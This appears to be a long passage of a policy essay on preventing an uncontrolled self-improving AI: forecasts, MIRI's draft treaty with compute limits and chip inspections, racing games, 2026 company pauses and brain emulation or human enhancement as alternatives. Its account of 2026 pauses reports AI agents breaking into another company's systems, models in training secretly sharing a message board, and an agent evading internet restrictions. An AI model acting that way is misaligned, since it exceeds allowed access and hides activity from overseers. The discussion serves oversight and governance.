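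AI still leads emulation when the chance of failure is included. The institute's experts give very capable AI an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, which implies roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. Sandberg's figures imply about a 20 per cent chance of emulation by 2053. In his model, emulation has almost no chance of arriving before 2040, so AI could take another decade and probably still come first.

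But the forecasts for emulation come mainly from one person's twelve-year-old model, and its date depends on which price curve he used. The AI Impacts survey of 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for AI, only four years before the model's median of 2064 for emulation. Forecasters also read much of the same news and may all be wrong in the same direction. The case for AI arriving first therefore rests more on what people have already built than on these medians. AI does a large share of the work of improving AI, whereas nobody has emulated a worm. There are no comparable forecasts for amplification, but its genetic methods are at least about two decades from producing a scientist.

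A long stall in AI would change the date and perhaps the order of arrival. Rapid progress may be easier to recognize than a stall. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect a late date should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, or completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself. Claude was about halfway to the first threshold in August 2026, according to Anthropic's own figures, if leading the work counts as automating it.

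## Whether delay or coordination could prevent an uncontrolled seed AI

Companies or governments could deliberately slow AI development for a long time to avoid an uncontrolled seed AI, meaning a self-improving AI whose goals and limits its makers cannot reliably set or enforce. But a slowdown might achieve little if anyone able to build such an AI refused to take part.

### How many people have to agree

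Yudkowsky (2008) sorted plans for reducing the risk by how much cooperation they need. A local strategy needs one group with enough talent, determination and money to complete a particular task. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as the world's governments, to act in a certain way. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group refuses. He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes work, usually after decades of effort, and unanimous ones are impossible in practice.

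The strategies that could work depend on how much damage one AI can do. If the first badly designed AI can't cause a global catastrophe, and well-designed AIs can protect people from a few bad ones, laws that make most developers careful may be enough. But if a single uncontrolled AI could wipe out humanity whatever other AIs did, an agreement among most developers would only postpone the disaster. Yudkowsky compares this to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs eventually turns up.

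He therefore described slowing a dangerous technology as difficult, because most people would have to cooperate, and halting one as usually impossible, because everyone would have to. His own plan needed only one group, which would build an AI that remained benevolent as it improved itself, before anyone else built AI to a lower standard. That AI could then protect people from later ones. The plan is extremely demanding because the group would have to succeed on its first attempt.

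People have often held back valuable technologies without unanimous agreement. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A, which American regulators barred from human trials for decades. Countries with very different cultures have often adopted similar restrictions without a treaty. But most of the restraints she lists could still be worthwhile if a few people broke them. The scientist in China who edited human embryos in 2018 affected only a few children, whereas one defector with an uncontrolled seed AI might affect everyone.

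Editing an embryo takes only a small laboratory, while training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest features. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty published by MIRI, estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the most dangerous research.

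An agreement in 2026 would therefore need the consent of a few companies and the governments that can control them, mainly the United States and China. These governments could withhold chips from potential defectors without persuading them. As long as dangerous AI needs a lot of computing power, a halt looks more like a majoritarian strategy than Yudkowsky allowed.

That condition is unlikely to last by itself. Scher and colleagues use the same estimate as Cunningham and colleagues, that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations today, at that rate it would take only 10²⁴ in a little over six years. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B each took four or five times 10²⁴, and both are open models, which anyone can download and modify. A defector who starts from an open model avoids most of the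 cost of training, and nobody can recall the copies.

Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they expect the next developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Grace quotes Yudkowsky's similar estimate that five other groups could build a world-destroying AI within two years of the leader.

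### Why MIRI came to support a treaty

The Singularity Institute once preferred Yudkowsky's local strategy to a treaty. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had suggested that governments restrict technologies such as AI worldwide. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) replied that such a treaty would be difficult to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give to whoever had it. The institute's main approach was to promote AI whose benevolent motives would stay stable as it improved itself. It was still open to some cooperation, and listed ways to avoid an AI arms race among the subjects worth studying.

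Fifteen years later, the same institute, now called MIRI, published a draft of the kind of treaty it had doubted. Its researchers still expect a treaty to be difficult, but they have lost confidence in the alternative. Scher and colleagues define a superintelligence as an AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They argue that companies are not on track to solve the alignment problem (how to make AI pursue the goals people intend) before building one. They conclude that the only acceptable course is to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence until the problem is solved, even if that takes decades.

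Grace had already pointed out an inconsistency in the older attitude. Some people had been ambitious enough to try to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet thought it delusional to hope that companies and governments might agree to wait. She argued that people should judge both plans by the same standard, though she did not claim that waiting was easy.

The way developers build AI has also made a treaty easier to enforce. In 2010, the institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would require new insight, which inspectors can't easily detect. Developers now use many chips in large data centers. Inspectors can count the chips, and a large data center is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity.

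### What the draft agreement would do

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would form an executive council and could admit other powerful countries. The coalition would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, which is less than either R1 or gpt-oss-120B needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

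To enforce these limits, governments would first have to find the chips. Police and intelligence agencies would trace existing chips through supply records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices for the chips.

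A small hidden cluster of sixteen H100 chips could perform roughly 10²² training operations in a week and 10²⁴ in two years, assuming each chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second and training uses half of that capacity. A hundred such clusters linked over the internet could reach 10²⁴ in a week if they lost no efficiency, although in practice they would lose some. The limit on cluster size would therefore slow a lone violator, but inspectors would also have to look for groups that linked their computers.

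Limits on computing would weaken each year if algorithms kept improving. At the usual rate of improvement, about two years after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B, a year of training on sixteen chips could produce a model that matches it. A single discovery can also bring a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. They would therefore ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that approved training runs used only permitted methods.

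If a country stayed outside the agreement or openly broke it, the coalition would begin with export controls, diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could then use other means to disrupt the work. The restrictions would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems, although Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement might collapse before then.

Several of these measures resemble arms control, as the table shows.

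| Measure | Closest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits on training | The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran capped uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent | Physicists know how enriched uranium must be for a bomb, but nobody knows how much training is dangerous |
| Registration of chips | International inspectors keep account of nuclear material | Ordinary businesses use AI chips in very large numbers |
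| Inspections at short notice | The Chemical Weapons Convention allows them at any site | No country requested one in the convention's first 25 years |
| Limits on research | The Iran deal restricted work on better centrifuges | AI research overlaps with ordinary software work and needs no rare material |
| Force against a violator | Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 | The violator might have nuclear weapons |

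The measures for chips have fairly good precedents, but a worldwide ban on a whole line of civilian research has none. The nearest case is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development of such weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a large secret program for years after signing it. Even an agreement with good inspections can fail. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018.

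Another weakness, which has become more serious since publication, is that the draft limits training but leaves people free to run existing models. Scher and colleagues warn that limiting training would no longer be enough if trained models could substantially automate AI research, because they could then search for algorithms that need less computing. Governments would also have to monitor how people used AI, which would be more intrusive. Claude's growing share of the work at Anthropic suggests that such automation is getting closer.

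### Racing against a less careful rival

If one country slows down, a less careful one may build the AI first. Grace uses simple games to show that this risk does not always make racing sensible. Each of two players can build or hold back. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In this ordinary arms race, building is the better choice whatever the other player does. Grace then supposes that if either or both players build, there is a 50 per cent chance that everything is destroyed and each player loses ten units. The table gives a player's average result.

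| | Your rival builds | Your rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Whether a player should build depends on the chance of destruction. With her payoffs, building is always better if the chance is below 45 per cent, and holding back is always better if it is above 90 per cent. In between, each player does best by doing what the other does.

Grace made these payoffs up, and human extinction is much worse than losing ten times the cost of a research project. But the game also shows why disagreement about the danger matters so much. Two players who both put the chance of destruction at 60 per cent have good reason to wait if each can check on the other. If one thinks the chance is only 10 per cent, that player will build, and the worried player then does better by building too. Inspections can't solve this problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge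 that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

Grace also found a case in which a player should devote everything to safety even though the rival devotes everything to speed. In this model, half of the player's safety work also helps the rival, and making the likely winner's AI safer is worth more to the player than improving its own chance of winning. She doesn't have much confidence in such models, which give different answers under slightly different assumptions. They are still useful for testing the claim that competitors in a race have no choice but to put speed before safety.

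### Other objections to delay

A halt could add to the hardware overhang, making AI arrive more suddenly when the halt ended. But the overhang might grow slowly, since companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train new models. This objection is strongest against a halt that stops training but not chip production or research on algorithms. Grace agrees that steady progress now might be safer than a sudden jump later, but thinks the argument could count for or against a halt.

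MIRI's draft agreement reduces this danger by restricting research and keeping most chips under supervision. But a country that abandoned the agreement would still have its chips and could use them quickly. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them, which might force a country that broke the agreement to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They chose a milder plan partly because it seemed politically easier.

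Delay could also harm people who are ill now by postponing cures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still concludes that companies should slow down. Grace suggests that narrower AI tools could still speed up medical research during a delay, and MIRI's draft would allow many of them.

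About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Even if advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, a crude calculation suggests that delaying it by a year would save more of the people now alive than it would lose if the delay reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, whereas a delay that did not improve safety would only lead to more deaths.

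In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Bobby Allyn (2026) reports some critics' concern that a slowdown would consolidate the power of today's leading companies just as many others are trying to catch up. Whether it would do so largely depends on the rules. Followers can narrow the gap if the rules apply only to the most advanced developers, but if everyone faces the same ceiling, as in MIRI's draft, the leaders keep the stronger models they have already trained and nobody else is allowed to match them.

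The draft would also give governments new powers to track chips and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because the first aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but people who think it is far away would be accepting more surveillance for much less benefit.

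Grace argues that regulators don't need to understand AI well to delay it, because clumsy rules usually slow things down. Her argument works for a general slowdown, but regulators would need considerable expertise to stop only the dangerous research.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 people signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, it circulated among staff at the leading AI companies, and the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and argued that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. The blogger thezvi explains in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the signatories asked people to prepare for a possible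 slowdown, not to begin one.

Several companies did slow down soon afterward, without any agreement to do so. M. G. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the comparison was imperfect because no formal agreement required AI companies to follow such rules. The table lists the year's main measures, none of which required a competitor to stop.

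| Measure | Whom it bound | What it involved | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nobody | A call to prepare | None |
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI | A halt to some training | Two weeks |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Access for outside experts | Voluntary pledges |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | A halt to most work with its strongest models | Until it trusted its safeguards |
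| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents | Next exchange due by November |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary, with no legal force |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic | A later start for its next large model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Anthropic | A limit on using each new leading model to improve the next | Fourteen days, as a trial |

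OpenAI's pauses followed security failures. In July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI discovered only then that models in training had been sharing a message board for months, according to thezvi. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful behavior, for models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28.

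The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had evaded restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. thezvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November, so the pause held back its releases by about two months at most. These episodes show that a company will sometimes stop when it finds a serious problem, but they give little reassurance about problems it doesn't find.

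Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes three steps that Amodei proposed in September. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and the industry would jointly regulate the pace of progress, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic adopted the first step on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it. No company can carry out the other two steps alone, because they need governments.

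Governments did much less than Amodei asked for. Axios reported on September 25 that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue about superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Four days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These arrangements could help build the trust and inspection skills that a later agreement would need, but neither limits how fast anyone develops AI.

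### Anthropic's delay and the proposal for a speed limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before it began, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay and would make up for some of the lost time.

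Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than a hundred to follow. These moves may matter more than the six-week delay, since the staff can continue the work after the delay ends. But Diario TI describes the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, raising $81.3 billion, so its new shareholders would bear some of the cost of a longer pause.

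Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period for models more capable than any it has built before. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company will not use such a model to make its successor more capable for fourteen days after training, although it may use the model for safety and security research. Amodei wants the law to require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a government agency could extend. This would give people time to study each model before it helped build the next.

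A compulsory wait would set a minimum length for each round of improvement, which by Ord's argument rules out growth that approaches infinity. If every round had to wait 90 days for the previous model, there could be at most about four rounds a year, even if training took no time. A 14-day wait would allow 26. Progress could still be very fast, and developers could keep working with older models during each wait.

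The legal wait is one of five principles that Amodei proposes. The others are compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits by government agencies or licensed outsiders, evaluators inside every leading company, and a power to block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. He prefers limits based on ability to limits based on computing power. Limits on ability would target the actual danger and spare large but harmless models. But regulators can estimate a training run's computing use before the run begins, but can test a model's abilities only once it exists. Scher and colleagues chose limits on computing because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear.

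Amodei thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because he doesn't want authoritarian governments to build the most powerful AI first. His proposed law would slow American companies while export controls held back Chinese ones. This could work as long as the American lead lasts. If Scher and colleagues are right that the lead is about six months, two 90-day waits would use it up, unless Chinese developers also had to wait.

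Anthropic's critics think it is contributing to the race it wants to slow. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that a company could set an example of responsible behavior from second place, and that Anthropic's standards are too low anyway. Amodei accepts that voluntary measures aren't enough. Diario TI reports that he warns a single company that ignored them could endanger the public, which is essentially the premise that led Yudkowsky to despair of majoritarian strategies. Amodei therefore wants to make compliance compulsory.

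OpenAI published figures showing how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, has improved over time. It asked other companies to do the same and suggested using the measure to set the pace of progress. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, also proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that capped AIs make no difference to the final outcome unless they are powerful enough to stop others from building uncapped ones.

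### What the extra time would have to achieve

A delay prevents an uncontrolled seed AI only if it lasts forever or if people use it to learn how to control one. Hardly anyone proposes a permanent halt. Grace expects any delay to end eventually, and Yudkowsky thought that some mind would surpass human intelligence sooner or later. So even with a successful treaty, someone would eventually have to follow his local strategy of building a self-improving AI and getting it right, though with much more time to prepare.

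Suppose that each year of waiting brings a 5 per cent chance of finding a reliable way to control such an AI. This figure is invented to compare delays of different lengths. Anthropic's six weeks would give a chance of about 0.6 per cent, a six-month American pause about 2.5 per cent, two years about 10 per cent, and twenty years about 64 per cent. For short delays, doubling the rate of safety research does about as much good as doubling the time. But progress may not be steady. If researchers need to study more advanced models to learn how to control them, they would learn less during a long halt than these figures suggest.

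Grace thinks even a delay of a year or two could be valuable for other reasons. Relations between countries change, and public opinion can shift quickly, as it did about the new coronavirus in February 2020. A short delay might therefore lead to a longer one. Events in 2026 give her argument some support. Within a few months, several companies went from racing to publicly pausing, and Amodei went from proposing three steps to setting out the elements of a law. However, the pauses remained short, and none bound a competitor.

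Governments would also need time to prepare for a slowdown. They don't yet have a complete register of AI chips or reliable devices for monitoring what a chip is doing. Fudan University has summarized a proposal that makes a pause conditional on laboratories in several countries stopping together, with effective verification. Governments could begin preparing during a short pause and so make a longer one possible, but the work becomes harder as chips spread and dangerous models become cheaper to train.

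The most ambitious use of a short delay would be to have AI do the safety research. If it could do decades of alignment work in a year, a brief pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues are doubtful, because an AI weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the problem, and a more capable one may not be trustworthy. MIRI's draft therefore allows for decades of research by people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recommends making those people smarter in the meantime. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested drew hasty conclusions, which supports part of this doubt, since such mistakes would be especially dangerous in research on whether an AI is safe.

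## Bringing emulation or amplification forward instead

A long halt would give emulation and amplification time to catch up with AI, and sponsors could also speed them up. Bostrom uses the term differential technological development for this kind of planning, which tries to make protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. It appeals to people who doubt that anyone can suppress a technology forever but think they can influence what arrives before it.

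Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that one well-funded group can speed up a technology alone. To decide which of two technologies should come first, he asked whether each would help people deal with the other. For example, he wanted safe AI to come before nanotechnology because it could help people manage nanotechnology, whereas huge computers built with nanotechnology would make AI easier to build without making it easier to build safely. By the same test, emulated or enhanced people should come before seed AI if they would make it easier to control.

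### Whether money can change the order

Suppose that at the present rate of work AI is ten years away and emulation is fifty (both figures are invented). If doubling the effort halved the time, emulation would need five times its present effort to arrive at the same time as AI. That would be cheap by the standards of AI companies, since fewer than 500 people work on emulation directly. But hiring more people does not guarantee that anyone will work out how synapses behave, and researchers would want to emulate a mouse before they tried a person. If governments also delayed AI by twenty years, emulation would need only about 1.7 times its present effort. Extra funding is therefore much more likely to change the order if something also slows AI.

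Sponsors would have to choose carefully what to pay for, because some work that helps emulation could also speed up AI. Both need powerful computers, for example. *Superintelligence 27*, another session of the reading group on Bostrom's book, summarizes his reasons for thinking that faster hardware progress is probably bad: it brings AI sooner, lets people build AI with less understanding, and creates a larger hardware overhang. Better microscopes seem a safer investment because they have few direct uses in AI. Research on how neurons compute is riskier, since AI developers might use the results.

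### Why emulated people might be safer

The main attraction of emulation is that a faithful copy of a decent person should have that person's values without anyone having to specify them. Nobody knows how to write down everything a decent person cares about, or how to train an AI to care about it reliably. AI developers can also be tempted to finish a system before making it safe. Emulation developers might have less opportunity to do this, if any copy accurate enough to work also had roughly the right motives.

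If emulation came first, emulated researchers could help to control AI. Running at a thousand times human speed, they would have a thousand years to think about the problem in every calendar year, and they could monitor an AI that ran too fast for anyone else to follow. Progress toward emulation might also be easier to foresee than progress toward AI. Researchers can measure how much of a brain they have mapped, and governments would have warning of human emulations once a mouse emulation worked.

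Bostrom questions most of these advantages. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he accepts that people understand human minds better than artificial ones, but adds that they would understand a modified emulation less well, and that engineers could design an AI to be understood. He is unsure that human nature is a good model to copy, because humans are often not very nice. He thinks an emulation transition might be slower than an AI transition, because emulations might be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer. A slower transition would give people more time to respond, but would also make it likelier that many competing groups ended up sharing power, which he considers a danger in itself. The transition might also not be slow, since in Sandberg's simulations emulation could arrive very abruptly if neuroscience was the last requirement to be met.

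Another weakness of the argument from values is that copying someone's values may take more accuracy than copying her ability to do a job. Damage to certain frontal areas of the brain can impair a person's judgment and concern for others while leaving her intelligence test scores normal. A slightly inaccurate emulation might have similar faults. If it could still write software, a company would have a strong incentive to run thousands of copies before anyone had fixed the faults.

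### Brain-inspired AI as a by-product

Bostrom expected emulation research to lead first to neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, AI, which is a serious objection to speeding up that research. He wrote in The Conversation that programmers might need only a few more basic principles of the brain. An emulation program would spend decades collecting data on pieces of many brains before it could run a whole one, and someone would very likely use the data in the meantime. Developers could, for instance, train an artificial network to reproduce the recorded activity of real neurons as well as to give the right answers, and they might not need a complete scan of any brain to do so.

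Brain-inspired AI could combine the disadvantages of both routes. It would not be a copy of anyone, so it would have no particular person's values. It would also be messier than an AI that engineers had designed from the ground up, and it might be harder to understand. In a 2017 paper comparing the safety of the three kinds of machine intelligence, Daniel Eth reports that Bostrom considered brain-inspired AI the least safe.

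This objection is weaker now than when Bostrom made it. He was comparing brain-inspired AI partly with AI built from first principles, but an AI that borrows some ideas from neuroscience might be no harder to understand than the large trained networks people are building anyway.

A brain map could still speed up AI development if it revealed something developers don't know, such as how people learn a language from far less text than an AI model needs. Such a discovery would be most dangerous during a halt that limited computing power, because it could let a small group train a powerful model on the few chips it was allowed to keep.

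### How emulations might change

Even if the first brain emulation were a perfect copy, its owners would soon alter it if they wanted a cleverer one. They might change a few connections at random in each of a thousand copies, test them all, keep the best and repeat the process. Because this process selects only for test scores, the emulations could lose their kindness or caution without scoring any lower.

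The first people to be emulated might be poor candidates for this treatment. Early scanning would destroy the brain and might fail, so it would attract volunteers who were unusually willing to take risks. Random changes to an emulation would mostly do harm, and a volunteer who agreed to create and delete hundreds of damaged versions of himself might be less scrupulous than most people. If copies could pay for their own computers, the ones most eager to multiply would eventually outnumber the rest.

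The owners could reduce the danger by making small changes and leaving long gaps between rounds, so that each improved generation had time to check the next. Or they could stop after a modest gain and have the cleverer copies work on AI safety. Either plan could fail if a rival with the same technology was less patient. Developing uploads first therefore seems safest if one careful organization controls emulation or governments regulate it strictly, which is the same sort of coordination that AI requires. Uploads do have one advantage, because a search that gradually distorted human values might end somewhere between a very good outcome and extinction, whereas many people who worry about AI expect one extreme or the other.

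### Two transitions instead of one

If emulation came first, emulated people or someone else would probably still build AI from scratch later, since a mind designed for computers need not reproduce all the biology of a brain. Bostrom calls this the second transition. So the world would have to survive the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of AI.

*Superintelligence 27* gives his reasons for expecting the second transition to be safer than an AI transition without emulations. A new AI would cause less upheaval in a world that already contained many fast minds. The minds in charge would be closer to the AI in ability, so they should find it easier to control. If the emulations were cleverer than ordinary people, they would also do better research on how to control it. And the group that led in emulation might be so far ahead that it could develop AI without close rivals.

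He concludes that emulation probably lowers the risk of the AI transition, but that it is unclear whether the two transitions together are less risky than one. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if AI comes first, *e* the chance that the arrival of emulations causes one, and *b* the chance that AI causes one after emulations have arrived safely. Emulation first is the safer order if

1 − (1 − e)(1 − b) < a

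The table uses invented numbers. It assumes that the arrival of emulations carries a 10 per cent risk and that having them halves the risk from AI.

| Risk if AI comes first | Risk from emulation | Risk from later AI | Total risk if emulation comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 25% | 32.5% |
| 30% | 10% | 15% | 23.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |

On these assumptions, developing emulation first is safer only if the original risk from AI is above about 18 per cent. This illustrates Bostrom's main condition, that promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who is pessimistic about people's ability to control AI, since an optimist would be adding a new danger to reduce one they already consider small.

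A push for emulation may produce brain-inspired AI instead. Suppose brain-inspired AI would carry a 40 per cent risk, compared with 30 per cent for ordinary AI. Then the push lowers the risk by 6.5 percentage points if it makes emulation arrive first, and raises it by 10 if it makes brain-inspired AI arrive first. The push would have to succeed about one and a half times as often as it backfired just to avoid raising the overall risk.

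This helps to explain another of Bostrom's conditions, that emulation and AI should be likely to arrive at about the same time. Extra funding might then put emulation narrowly ahead. If emulation is decades behind, the funding will probably not change which comes first, but AI developers can still use what emulation researchers discover. Emulation seems to be decades behind, so Bostrom's reasoning gives little support to promoting it unless AI development stops for a long time.

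### Making people smarter first

The same calculation is more favourable to amplification. A generation of people somewhat cleverer than their parents would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe merely by existing. If their arrival carried a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and they too halved the risk from AI, having them first would be safer whenever the original risk from AI was above about 4 per cent. It is harder to show that they would reduce the risk from AI at all.

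*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), a blog essay, argues in detail that amplifying human intelligence would make AI safer. It begins with a thought experiment called the reversal test. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would make AI safer. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the best one for safety, so a higher level would probably be better.

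The essay argues more specifically that controlling a powerful AI depends more on good ideas than building one does. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. People who fail to build a powerful AI can learn from the failure and try again, but those who build one and fail to control it may not get a second chance. They therefore have to rely on theory and foresight, which demand more intelligence than trial and error does.

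Enhanced people might also reduce the incentive to build AI. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, the promise of cures would be a weaker reason to risk building it. Today's AI researchers can dismiss outside critics as people who don't understand the technology, but that would be harder if most of the critics were clearly smarter and better informed than the researchers.

Yudkowsky has long been interested in this route. In the 2006 draft of his chapter, he said he had considered both AI and human enhancement at the start of his career, and chose AI mainly because he did not expect enhancement to arrive in time to make much difference. He thought it would be a mistake to stop working on safe AI in the hope that enhanced people would do it better, because that would be disastrous if AI arrived first.

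He and Soares now give enhancement a much larger role. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they call it the most promising option they know of for the period after a shutdown of AI development, though not the only one worth pursuing. They think controlling a superintelligence is possible in principle but that today's researchers are nowhere near a solution. They compare them to alchemists, who felt they understood how to make gold and could not tell that feeling from actual understanding. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might learn to notice their own rationalizations, and eventually stop expecting ideas to work when they won't.

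Yudkowsky and Soares also think that moderately enhanced people would have much the same emotions and motives as everyone else. But they worry that a team of supergeniuses might try to seize power, so they suggest choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and placing them within a well-designed institution. This reply is reasonable for small enhancements but less convincing for large ones. Yudkowsky himself warned in 2006 that the danger of insanity grows as a mind moves further from the ordinary human design.

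Yudkowsky's recommendation has changed more than his opinion on timing. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, he and Soares say that enhancement could not save people from an AI breakthrough in 2028 or 2032. They don't expect enhanced researchers to win a race against AI companies, so they want to shut the companies down first. A shutdown would answer his earlier objection that AI might arrive before the enhanced people did, but in 2008 he thought that halting a technology was usually impossible.

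### How long the halt would have to last

A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* points out that enhanced children would need at least 20 to 25 years to become researchers. Parents also cannot yet have a greatly enhanced child. In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one participant guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within five to ten years. Another guesses that raising intelligence by even 20 or 30 IQ points would take about fifty years, because researchers would want to see one slightly modified generation reach adulthood before they attempted more.

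On the faster guess, the first greatly enhanced researchers would start work between about 2051 and 2061. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that they would then need years or decades to solve the problem. If they took ten years, the halt would have to last until sometime between about 2061 and 2071, or 35 to 45 years from now.

Defenders of amplification reply that nobody can be sure when AI will arrive, so bringing amplification forward is worthwhile even if it will probably still come too late. To see how much this could matter, suppose AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, except during a halt, when it has no chance. The table gives the chance that enhanced researchers would start work before AI arrived.

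| When the researchers are ready | No halt | Twenty-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| In 35 years (embryo methods, slower) | 17% | 46% |
| In 25 years (embryo methods, faster) | 28% | 77% |
| In 10 years (a method for adults) | 60% | 100% |

With these invented figures, speeding up embryo methods by ten years adds 11 percentage points without a halt and 31 with one, so the halt and the research make each other more valuable. A method that worked on adults would have a much larger effect, because scientists who are already trained could use it.

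People disagree about whether such a method is likely. The discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* mentions that brain implants and signaling molecules might, in theory, be much faster. *FAQ*, a defense of genetic enhancement on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the alternatives "are not at all obviously faster". Present implants mostly restore lost abilities, so there is little reason to count on a short halt being enough. Work on implants could also have a harmful by-product. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that scientists might begin to decode how brains store thoughts, and that AI researchers would exploit the unfinished work before anyone could use it to enhance people.

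### Smarter people might build AI sooner

Enhanced people could choose to work on making AI more powerful, as many clever people already do. Bostrom accepted that enhancement would bring machine superintelligence sooner but still preferred enhancement. *HIA and X-risk part 2* explains why this could be a bad choice. Research on controlling AI is now behind research on its capabilities. Even if enhancement sped up both equally, control research would still be behind when superintelligence arrived, and superintelligence would arrive sooner.

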